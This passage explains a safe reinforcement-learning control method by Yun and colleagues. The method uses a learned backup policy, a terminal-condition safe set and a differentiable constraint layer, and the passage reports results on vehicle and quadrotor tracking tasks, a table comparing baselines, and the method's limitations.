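One approach starts with a small set B around a resting point or steady motion, and a linear controller that provably keeps the system in B. Classical control theory provides both. Outside B, a network steers the system towards it. In training, the network scores βᴺ if the system reaches B in N steps without a violation, with β slightly below 1, and zero otherwise. With β = 0.99, arriving after 20 steps scores 0.82 and arriving after 100 steps scores 0.37, so the network learns to bring the system to B quickly.

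Let x_b(τ) be the state that the backup policy reaches τ seconds after leaving x, and let h_B be negative or zero exactly in B. With the signs used here, Yun and colleagues define

W(x) = max{ max over τ from 0 to T of h(x_b(τ)),  h_B(x_b(T)) },

and C_T is the set of states with W(x) ≤ 0. The inner maximum is the backup policy's value function for the horizon T, and the second entry adds the terminal condition.

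A system that starts in C_T and follows the backup policy never leaves C_T. After s seconds, the rest of the predicted trajectory is still safe and ends in B after another T − s seconds. The linear controller then keeps the system in B for the remaining s seconds, so the new state is also in C_T. A simulation of length T therefore establishes safety for unlimited time. Nobody has to verify the backup network, because the simulated trajectory is the evidence of safety. If the network fails to bring the system safely into B within T seconds from some state, that state is not in C_T.

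In the braking example, let B be the set of states in which the car is stationary, and let the backup brake fully. The start at 0.7 m and 1 m/s is in C_T for T = 1, since the car stops after 1 s with 20 cm to spare. The same start is not in C_T for T = 0.8, because the car is still moving at 0.2 m/s. With the terminal condition, a short horizon makes the method reject safe starts, whereas without it the test accepted unsafe ones.

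A second network performs the task. Its last layer replaces each proposed command with the closest one that satisfies a list of constraints. For each of many points along the predicted backup trajectory, a constraint limits how fast the command may reduce the safety margin there, and this limit falls to zero as the margin does. A similar constraint ensures that the trajectory still reaches B. All the constraints are linear in the command, so a fast solver can find the closest permitted one. Training includes this layer, so the network learns to do its task within the constraints.

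Yun and colleagues tested two tasks in which the desired path deliberately leaves the allowed region. A vehicle with three state variables has to follow a path that swings 2.5 m to each side, but must stay within 1.8 m of the centre. A quadrotor with ten state variables has to fly a vertical loop whose top is half a metre above a ceiling. For each method, they trained ten policies and ran each 1,000 times. The table gives the share of runs without a violation and the typical error in following the path.

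| Method | Vehicle: safe runs | Vehicle: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe runs | Quadrotor: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small penalty for violations | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Large penalty for violations | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Filter with an explicit barrier function | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Earlier backup method (model predictive shielding) | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
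| Yun and colleagues, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Yun and colleagues, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of the learned backup, which roughly halved the error in both tasks. With it, the quadrotor could recover from 84 per cent of relevant states, up from 60 per cent, and from 69.3 per cent of those near the ceiling, up from 35.5 per cent. In a separate vehicle test with a longer horizon, C_T at one speed covered 98.18 per cent of the largest possible safe set, as computed on a Hamilton-Jacobi grid.

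When Yun and colleagues removed the constraint layer from the trained quadrotor policy, no run was safe. When they added it only after training, every run was safe, but the tracking errors were 41 to 45 per cent larger. Each decision took 0.62 ms on a graphics processor, and training the task policy took almost 13 hours. The method needs no grid over the state space, so the computation it requires does not grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

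The guarantee holds only if the system starts in C_T and the dynamics are known and free of disturbances. The theorem also assumes that the constraints are enforced along the whole backup trajectory, but the software enforces them only at finitely many points and sampling times. Yun and colleagues cite results that close this gap if the dynamics are Lipschitz and the sampling is fast enough. They have not yet tested the method on hardware. With disturbances, one simulated backup trajectory would no longer prove safety, and the controller would have to compute a set containing every trajectory the backup might produce in the time available for each decision.
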